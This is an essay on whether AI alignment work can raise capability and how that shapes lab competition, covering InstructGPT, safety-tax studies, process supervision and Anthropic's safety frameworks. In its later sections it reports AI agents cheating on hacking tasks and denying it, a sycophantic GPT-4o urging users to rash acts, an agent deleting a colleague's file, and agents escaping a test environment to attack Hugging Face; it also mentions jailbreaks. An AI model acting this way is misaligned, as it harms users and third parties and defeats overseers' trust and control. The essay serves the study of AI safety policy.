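# If making AI safer also makes it better: consequences for AI labs and AI races

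## What a negative alignment tax is and why it matters to competing labs

An AI system is aligned when it does what the people responsible for it intend, without deceiving or harming anyone. Aligning a system takes researchers' time, computing power and payments to human raters, and sometimes makes it worse at tasks that customers care about. The alignment tax, or safety tax, is this extra use of resources or loss of performance compared with a stated alternative, usually the same system without the alignment work. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which he credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

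An alignment tax is negative when the alignment method makes a system more capable or more valuable than the alternative. This falls outside the range described in *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, which runs from no tax to a maximum tax. With no tax, alignment doesn't reduce performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and no system. According to the entry, the real tax is somewhere in between.

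Whether the alignment tax is positive or negative matters because AI labs compete. Jan Leike, who co-led an early alignment project at OpenAI, divides the tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: lost performance, development expense, and delay before release. Suppose several labs have equally capable models, and one lab's model becomes worse at, say, coding when the lab aligns it. Customers who care about coding then have a reason to move to a lab that skipped the alignment work. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, since a business that rents a model over the internet can easily switch suppliers. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use, though the products also differed in other ways and Leike treats this only as a correlation.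 Even a lab with no competitors would face some pressure to skip alignment work, because each month of delay loses revenue from customers who would have paid for the unaligned model.

Christiano distinguished two responses to the alignment tax. One is to get labs to accept the tax, either by persuading them individually or by coordinating them so that none undercuts the others. The other is to reduce it. According to *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020), researchers can do this by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by finding ways to align the algorithms labs already use. An alignment method with a negative tax would go further than either response, since even a lab with no interest in safety would adopt it for its own benefit.

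### InstructGPT: a gain and a loss in the same model

The standard historical example shows both a positive and a negative alignment tax. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages. This made it knowledgeable, but it was awkward to use because continuing a text is different from following an instruction. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) retrained GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly.

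It works in three steps. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote model answers to some 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of a further set of prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the reward model r learns by minimising the average of

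−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred answer gets the clearly higher score. In the last step the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained on human answers.

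On prompts from OpenAI's customers, the contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 more often than not. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, give or take 3 points, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT's outputs contained made-up information about half as often, 21% against 41%. Turning GPT-3 into the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 to train GPT-3 itself. Leike roughly guesses that the whole development cost, including staff, was 5–20% of GPT-3's.

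However, the same training lowered scores on standard academic tests. Ouyang and colleagues recovered part of the loss by mixing in the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on during reinforcement learning, and they called the resulting model InstructGPT. The scores below are for the largest models, without worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with original text mixed in |
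|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Reasoning over paragraphs (DROP) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French–English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Everyday inference (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The repair looks better when the prompt includes worked examples, with reading comprehension returning to GPT-3's level and the DROP score coming within two points of it. But some of the tax remained, and Ouyang and colleagues worried that it gives people an incentive to use models that are unaligned but better at these tasks.

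For most of OpenAI's customers, the tax was negative. Classification and question answering, which academic tests favour, made up only about 18% of what they used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. But the models were "aligned" mainly in the sense of being helpful. Where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in training, the team put helpfulness first, and the finished model would usually follow a harmful instruction. Raters were therefore judging the models largely on the quality that RLHF had trained into them. RLHF made the product better than raw GPT-3, but further training to refuse harmful requests could easily make it worse than a model trained with RLHF for helpfulness alone. Leike notes that the preference figures leave out content restrictions, which may carry their own tax.

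### Why later measurements disagree

Most recent studies start from a model that is already useful and add safety training to it, which is a harder test. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the performance tax as

tax = Φ(model before safety training) − Φ(model after it)

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, so that a gain shows up as a negative number. They put Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, through two common stages of safety training. Its score on a test of refusing harmful requests rose from 56.6 to 99.9. Its score on following precise instructions fell from 67.3 to 43.3, broad academic knowledge slipped from 71.1 to 69.0, and graduate-level science questions went up, from 22.9 to 26.9. One training run produced a large tax, a small tax and a gain, depending on the test.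 A modified procedure, which strips out of each safety update the part that interferes with general ability, brought instruction-following back to 57.7, with somewhat weaker refusals at 94.5.

The largest losses occur in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples and then tested it on mathematics and science.

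| Version of s1.1-32B | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After training on short, fixed refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After training on refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals erased the entire gain from reasoning training and left the model below the 40.8% scored by the ordinary model it was built on. Those refusals all contain the same brief stretch of thinking, which may have taught the model to think less about everything. Results varied among the other models that Huang and colleagues tried. With the long-reasoning refusals, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only about one point on the science test, while LIMO32B lost eight and became no safer.

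Methods that introduce safety earlier, or explicitly protect reasoning, do much better. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up roughly 1% of the training text. The share of test scenarios in which the model picked the misaligned action fell from 45% to 9%. Average scores on seven general benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 points, which the team considers marginal. That is still a positive tax if the drop is real, but training was too expensive to repeat, so chance may account for some of the difference.

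*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reports removing the tax on reasoning in models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. At each training step, the method compares the change that would improve safety with the change that would improve reasoning. Where the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety change. For small steps, this guarantees that the safety update does not hurt reasoning. The model also practises mathematics and coding throughout training. The paper counts any improvement in reasoning as zero tax, so its measure could not detect a negative tax.

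*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) reports the clearest recent gain. They trained Qwen3 base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, on a mixture of safety problems and general problems, all laid out as the goal, the relevant knowledge, the possible consequences and the best course. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 25.4% to 4.9% and the average score on general tasks rose from 70.3 to 77.1. In the smallest model, the general score nearly doubled, from 29.8 to 58.6. These gains can't all be credited to safety, because the training included general tasks and a base model can improve a great deal with any practice at answering questions. After all the models had gone through ordinary instruction training, Zhao and colleagues claim only that theirs stay safer without losing general ability.

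Much of the disagreement seems to come from what the aligned model is compared with. Alignment training often looks like an improvement over a raw model that nobody would want to sell. For labs competing for customers, however, the relevant comparison is a model already polished for sale, and adding safety training to such a model reduces its reasoning accuracy by anywhere from nothing to half, depending on the method. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also finds that studies of the tax measure different things, and recommends testing safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

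### From a measurement to a strategy

Some alignment researchers nevertheless built a strategy around a negative tax. In 2024 they argued that so much money is going into more capable AI that somebody will build very powerful systems whether or not safety researchers approve, and that a plan that ignores this is unrealistic. A careless lab would have no reason to refuse a safety method with zero tax, but no reason to adopt it either. If the method also made models markedly more capable, a lab that left it out would fall behind. On this view, the best safety method is one that labs need in order to stay competitive, and ideally it would also remove the risk of catastrophe.

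Their early evidence was RLHF, which every leading lab adopted, probably more to improve its product than from fear of disaster. They did not think RLHF was good enough for much more powerful systems, and they hoped for successors, such as rewarding a model for each sound step of its reasoning or building systems whose own goals include the interests of others. They acknowledged that labs could pass off ordinary capability progress as safety work.

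One critic replied that the phrase "alignment tax" covered three different quantities. All three concern transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

- The nearest-system gap is how much harder it is to build the safe transformative AI closest to present technology than the dangerous one closest to it.
- The likely-system gap is how much harder it is to build the kind of transformative AI that people are likely to build if it must also be safe, compared with building it safe or not.
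- The average effect on usefulness is how much, on average, effort spent on alignment takes away from what AI can do.

Measurements so far cover only alignment's average effect on usefulness, and the average tax can be negative while both gaps stay positive. Suppose the nearest dangerous system is ten years of research away and the nearest safe one is fifteen. An alignment technique then makes today's models much better research assistants, and the distances shrink to eight and twelve years. Alignment work has made AI more useful, but safe AI still takes four years longer than dangerous AI. The likely-system gap can also stay positive. If most of the designs that labs are likely to pursue would be unsafe, insisting on a safe one rules out most of the easy routes, however helpful today's alignment methods are in today's products. Leike gives a reason to expect this when he argues that present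 techniques will stop working once models do things that people struggle to evaluate.

The strategy's proponents conceded that a gain in usefulness does not by itself make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. They wanted a narrower class of techniques, strong enough to draw labs away from the dangerous designs they would otherwise choose. Whether a negative tax helps in practice therefore depends on three further claims. The first is that profitable safety techniques spread by themselves, because labs that want customers will copy them. The second is that a safety-minded lab among the builders of the most capable systems leads the others to raise their safety standards, which is the idea behind the "race to the top" of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The third and boldest is that work advancing both safety and capability is good on balance, even though it may speed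 up dangerous technology as well as protective technology.

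## When safety pays, what does competition spread?

A hypothetical example shows how a profitable safety technique could spread by itself. Two equally good labs compete for a large contract, and each has a 50% chance of winning. Suppose a new safety method makes a model slightly worse at the job, so that a lab using it alone wins only 40% of the time. If both labs used it, each would be back at 50% with a safer model. But either could then gain ten percentage points by dropping it, so without an agreement or a rule, neither is likely to keep it. Now suppose the method improves the model and raises a lone user's chance to 60%. One lab adopts it to get ahead, and the other adopts it to catch up. Each lab's chance is then back to 50%, and both models are safer, even if neither lab cares about safety.

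The outcome changes if a lab can take the method apart. Say it has a useful part, which makes the model follow instructions more accurately and adds 12 points, and an oversight part, in which people check the model's riskier actions, which costs 5. To keep the arithmetic simple, let a lab's chance of winning be

50 + its own points − its rival's points

The table gives the lab's chance, in per cent, for each combination.

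| The lab uses | Rival uses neither part | Rival uses the useful part | Rival uses both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 50 | 38 | 43 |
| The useful part | 62 | 50 | 55 |
| Both parts | 57 | 45 | 50 |

A lab that only wants to win does best with the useful part alone, whatever its rival does. The whole package beats doing nothing, by 57% to 50%, so a study that compared those two options would correctly report a negative alignment tax (−7 points). But a lab under competitive pressure compares the package with its best available alternative, the useful part alone, and against that the package has a tax of +5 points. Both labs would therefore drop the oversight.

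The oversight would survive if the labs couldn't separate it from the useful part, if buyers noticed it and paid for it, or if someone required both labs to keep it.

### Can labs separate the safe part from the useful part?

In 2023, one AI researcher pointed out that constraints make a language model worth paying for. A raw model like GPT-3 can continue a document in almost any direction, but most of them are useless to a business. Instruction tuning and RLHF rule out most of what the model could write, and much more of what remains is useful. Customers often give up some ability in exchange for reliability. The researcher also argued that some abilities that feature in disaster scenarios have no buyers. Nobody today would pay extra for a system that plans billions of years ahead, so a lab could keep its models from doing so at almost no cost. That seems right for the extreme case, but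 it's less reassuring about agents that work for many hours without supervision, which customers do want and which are also harder to oversee.

In *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, makes a more commercial version of the case. It compares alignment to the F-16 fighter. A small group of designers insisted on a light, agile aircraft when military leaders favoured heavier ones, and air forces around the world later bought the F-16 because it fought well, whether or not they shared the designers' theories. AE Studio thinks RLHF spread among the leading labs for the same reason. It lists ten recent techniques that improve both alignment and performance, but accepts that not every alignment technique will improve both.

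AE Studio has an interest in this conclusion, since the essay also calls for government and industry to support research programmes like its own. Many of the essay's ten examples resemble the useful part of the package above. One trains models to criticise wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and another marks each step of a solution right or wrong. Both produce more correct answers, but neither tests how a model responds to harmful requests. The essay also proposes computing credits and preferential government contracts for firms that adopt good alignment methods. These incentives would hardly be necessary if all such methods spread by themselves.

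A commenter on the original proposal for a negative-tax strategy raised the problem of separation. Suppose an AI agent thinks through the consequences of each action before taking it. The developer can have it consider whether the action will work, what resources it will take, whether it is ethical, or all three. Thinking ahead may well make the agent more capable, but the ethical check takes a little extra time, so it has a small positive tax. The commenter thought RLHF was similar, because a lab could tell its raters to ignore harm and the model would probably be just as useful.

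The strategy's proponents replied that some techniques can serve either alignment or capability, depending on how a developer uses them, while others inherently improve both. They accepted that techniques of the first kind need not have a negative alignment tax. They put RLHF in the second group because it does far more to a raw model's behaviour than teach it to refuse things.

RLHF as labs practise it fits the commenter's description better. Customers liked InstructGPT even though its training put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese lab DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model, describes training that handles helpfulness and safety separately. One reward model learned helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers, and another learned safety from 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe. A lab could use the first without the second. DeepSeek used both,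 and added a filter around the model in its own service. When harmful requests were disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of them without the filter and 4.3% with it. But anyone can download R1 and run it without the filter, and DeepSeek can only advise them to add something similar.

### Process supervision and the prediction that it would spread

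Process supervision, which rewards a model for each sound step of its reasoning, is a better candidate for an inseparable technique. The usual alternative, outcome supervision, rewards only the final answer. Step-by-step rewards should help a model solve hard problems because they show where a solution went wrong. They should also make the model safer, because people approve the reasoning itself and don't reward a right answer reached through a wrong argument. A lab can't easily get the better problem-solving without the added safety.

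Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, tested the idea at OpenAI, with Jan Leike among the team. A model built on GPT-4 wrote step-by-step solutions to competition mathematics problems. Human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake, and produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A process reward model then learned to predict the labels. It scored a whole solution by the probability that every step was right:

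score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where pᵢ is the predicted probability that step i is correct. For comparison, the team trained an outcome reward model on whether solutions reached the right final answer, which a computer could check without human help.

The researchers tested each reward model by having the first model write many solutions to a problem, then picking the one the reward model scored highest. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. It beat the outcome reward model and a majority vote among the solutions, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased. On recent physics, chemistry and mathematics exams, which the models could not have seen in training, process supervision scored 72.9%, outcome supervision 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

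The two large reward models had been trained on different data, which made the comparison less controlled. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model instead of humans to label them, and process supervision again performed better. They concluded that process supervision had a negative alignment tax and that this could lead to wider adoption, though they didn't know whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

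However, the experiment tested only how well a reward model chooses among finished solutions. The model that wrote the solutions never trained on the rewards. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left that training for later work, and process supervision ran into trouble there.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and logic problems with answers that a computer could check. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The rewards covered only whether the answer was correct and whether the response had the right format. On AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek had also tried process reward models and lists them among its unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons:

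- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- The model learns to exploit mistakes in the reward model, and retraining the reward model to stop this takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

This is compatible with the 2023 result. A reward model that only picks from finished answers can make occasional mistakes without much harm, because the model writing the answers isn't learning to fool it. In reinforcement learning, thousands of updates push the model towards whatever scores well, including steps that merely look correct. *DeepSeek-R1* confirms that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers, but finds that their advantage in large-scale training is too small to justify the extra computation. It also warns that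 its failure with the method doesn't prove the method can't work.

Later research points the same way. *Stop Summation* (2025) traces much of the cheating to valuing a step by the sum of the rewards that follow it, and proposes using the lowest of those rewards instead. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) still found that most reinforcement learning for reasoning relied on outcome rewards and that process reward models' scores were often noisy. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), process rewards are unnecessary where a computer can check the answer, but outcome rewards alone may not be enough for subjective work such as creative writing. The largest American labs publish little about their training, so they may use more step-by-step feedback than this literature suggests.

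Published evidence suggests that the predicted adoption of process supervision has mostly not happened in mathematics and coding, where the case for it looked strongest. Process supervision outperformed the alternative that OpenAI tested in 2023, but by 2025 labs had a better alternative, reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, which needed no human labellers. The safety argument against rewarding outcomes alone still applied, because a model can earn full reward for a right answer reached through bad reasoning.

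DeepSeek did accept a small loss of performance to make R1's reasoning easier to read. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so when training R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. Readable reasoning helps anyone trying to supervise a model, and in this case users wanted it too.

### What buyers reward and what they miss

If buyers could see every kind of misbehaviour, they might pay for the oversight that labs would otherwise drop. But in April 2025, users approved of an update to GPT-4o that made it behave worse. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

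OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before launch, the new version did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, could see by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

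The correction took only days, and user feedback helped prompt it. But the worse version had scored better on the measurements a company would normally use to choose between products. OpenAI has since promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch even when user tests look good. Competition for approval gives a lab no reason to overrule customers' first impressions in this way.

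Cheating by AI agents is even harder for customers to notice. An agent cheats, or "reward hacks", when it satisfies the check on its work without doing the work properly. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a study by the security company Dreadnode of 22 leading models on 23 hacking tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% without cheating. One way they cheated was by finding a published solution online. A buyer who looked only at the pass rate would therefore have favoured models that cheated successfully, and a lab that trained its model to stop cheating would have seen its score fall. The strictest warning cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated isn't reliable either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*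 that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them didn't admit it when asked.

Independent testing can give buyers the missing information. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave on its safety tests. The cheating test puts agents through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. In one, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates below come from the tracker and from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

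| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and the bottom, however, is far too large to be due to chance. A good result on cheating doesn't guarantee safety in other ways, and Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in labs caring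 about such scores.

The tracker is too new to have caused these differences. OpenAI and Anthropic had reduced cheating before any customer could look up the rates, perhaps because an agent that deletes a colleague's files is a bad product. Public scores could strengthen that incentive and extend it to labs whose customers haven't yet noticed the problem. They work less well when the victim isn't a customer, because a lab's customers could still be satisfied with the agent. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to fool the test's scoring system.

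### Safety that still costs time

Some of the measures OpenAI took in response to the Hugging Face attack clearly had a positive tax. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced tighter security for research and wider monitoring of models' written reasoning. It cited the attack and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

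Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after alignment tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

Some of this delay may have made the product better. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table, and businesses have good reason to want an agent that stays within its instructions. But OpenAI went without a new flagship model in the meantime, while its rivals were free to release theirs. That was a disadvantage even if the delay improved the product, and a lab desperate for revenue might not have been able to wait.

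OpenAI accepted these costs, which fits another part of the 2023 argument, that small taxes are prohibitive only in a fiercely competitive market. If a few large companies dominate AI, each may have enough slack to absorb them. Leike had guessed that a 10% loss of performance could be prohibitive, yet OpenAI accepted 20% more computing. The two aren't equivalent, because customers notice a worse model at once, whereas a lab can absorb a computing bill for a while. Another prediction in the 2023 argument was that the race between the big companies would quickly settle into a slow and comfortable oligopoly, which hasn't happened. Gray Swan's tracker lists five new models from OpenAI and Google between 10 and 18 November 2026.

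A rule that binds every lab would remove the competitive penalty without requiring any slack. In the invented example, a lab that keeps the oversight while its rival drops it wins 45% of the time, but if both must keep it, each wins 50% of the time. For this reason, the 2023 argument included a recommendation for government mandates, with a comparison to the rules on nuclear power. OpenAI has moved some way towards this idea. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that labs should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. This documentation takes time and adds nothing that a customer would pay for, so competition alone is unlikely to spread it.

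## Anthropic's "race to the top" and whether rivals follow

Anthropic's strategy is meant to spread safety practices that cost money and that customers wouldn't pay for directly. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, sets it out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November 2026. A lab that builds AI carefully can influence its rivals in several ways:

- It publishes safety techniques that other labs can adopt.
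- Its practices attract talented people, so labs competing for the same people copy the practices.
- Customers and journalists sometimes put similar pressure on the other labs.
- It publishes detailed analyses of risk, which help the public and governments oversee the industry.

Amodei gives the most detail about recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't name the practices or companies, so outsiders can't check this.

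This can happen without a negative alignment tax. In the earlier example, oversight lowered a lab's chance of winning a contract by 5 percentage points. Suppose that being the only lab with oversight also brings in recruits and goodwill worth 8 points. The lab is now 3 points better off, and its rival has a reason to adopt oversight too. Once both have it, a lab that dropped it would gain 5 points and lose 8. Oversight still makes the product slightly worse, but the benefit to the lab's reputation is larger. If that benefit were worth only 3 points, both labs would drop oversight, as before.

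Bau (2026), in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, describes the strategy as building the most powerful AI first so that a safety-conscious lab sets the norms. Amodei rejects the idea that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, and that a company in the lead also accelerates the whole field.

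### Amodei's sacrifices and Calvin's counter-examples

Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy largely by listing its commercial sacrifices for safety, and he would have none to list if all of its safety work paid for itself. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, criticised Anthropic's response to the backlash over a leaked bill it had drafted, and listed nine things the company had done that seemed to conflict with its warnings about AI. Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost, as Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*.

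The most striking example on Amodei's list concerned Mythos, a class of powerful Anthropic models. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, it gave access only to a few partners that were using them to strengthen cyber defences. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months. His list also included supporting California's AI safety law, SB 53, when regulation was unpopular, and refusing to sell to companies controlled from China.

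Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, gives Calvin's list in full and summarises Amodei's answers.

| Calvin's examples | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Computing deals worth $500 billion, an in-house chip team, Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks, and heavy spending on faster AI research | These are ordinary business and predate his call for the industry to slow down |
| Dropping the commitment to pause, and adding a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on models used inside the company | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
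| Telling Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked people were best understood as misconfiguration, saying "you can't do safety from second place", and drafting a bill that would override parts of state law | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's sacrifices were expensive, but thinks that other considerations left it little choice in several cases. The Mythos delay is still good evidence that the company will make sacrifices for safety, but much weaker evidence that rivals follow. Amodei himself says that competitors sometimes try to win Anthropic's customers by pointing to how strict its biological safeguards are.

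The first row of the table shows a problem with the strategy. If Anthropic has more influence at the frontier, almost anything that keeps it there can count as a contribution to safety, including a $500 billion computing bill. Judging the strategy therefore requires independent evidence that the influence is real, and the best place to look is in what other labs have done.

### Safety frameworks spread from Anthropic to the law

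In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level would require. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework and that 11 others have since adopted similar ones. The frameworks also became a basis for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and European Union rules. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish such frameworks whether or not they care about their reputation.

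Anthropic claims some credit for influencing its rivals. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that the other companies all followed Anthropic within a few months, but added that Anthropic sometimes follows them. In a review of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company also concludes that the policy got OpenAI and DeepMind to develop frameworks, but calls the overall results mixed.

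The order of events fits this account, and OpenAI's framework came three months after Anthropic's. But governments were also pressing companies to publish safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would do so. DeepMind published its framework days before the summit, so either Anthropic's example or government pressure could explain the timing. Anthropic's framework was probably the template for the others, though many companies wrote theirs because of government pressure. The two explanations are compatible, since a government can more easily demand something that a leading lab has already shown to be practical.

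Publishing a framework is also fairly easy. The hard part of the RSP was a commitment to pause, which Anthropic itself eventually dropped.

### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Under the original policy, Anthropic would stop developing and deploying more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment. Williams and Freund report two main reasons.

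The first was competition. The risk of catastrophe depends on every frontier developer, and if Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies could take the lead. Anthropic argued that it would then lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The second was that the policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

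The old commitment was weaker than it looked. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed this whenever a competitor was about to reach one of the danger levels without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but that people could easily mistake it for a binding promise.

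Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but it turned some of the stronger ones it had planned for future models, such as security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. In return, the company promised to publish a list of non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change, but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They had already doubted that the company would ever pause. They still worry that others will use the new version as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic largely evaluates itself.

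Before the change, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards work better at a similar cost. This promise helps good practices spread once one lab has adopted them, but it doesn't help with costly practices that every lab is waiting for another to adopt first. Anthropic's argument for the change is also an argument for regulation, which Williams and Freund think the company should have pushed harder for.

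### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

Anthropic did go first on another practice later in 2026. That September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for labs to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but, as Amodei put it, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and it has since begun working with these evaluators.

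Within about a day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk backed Amodei's call for slower development, although The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far the companies would go. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also from September, advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Anthropic made the remark about second place on Calvin's list after the Accord. The remark is in tension with Amodei's November essay, in which he says that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

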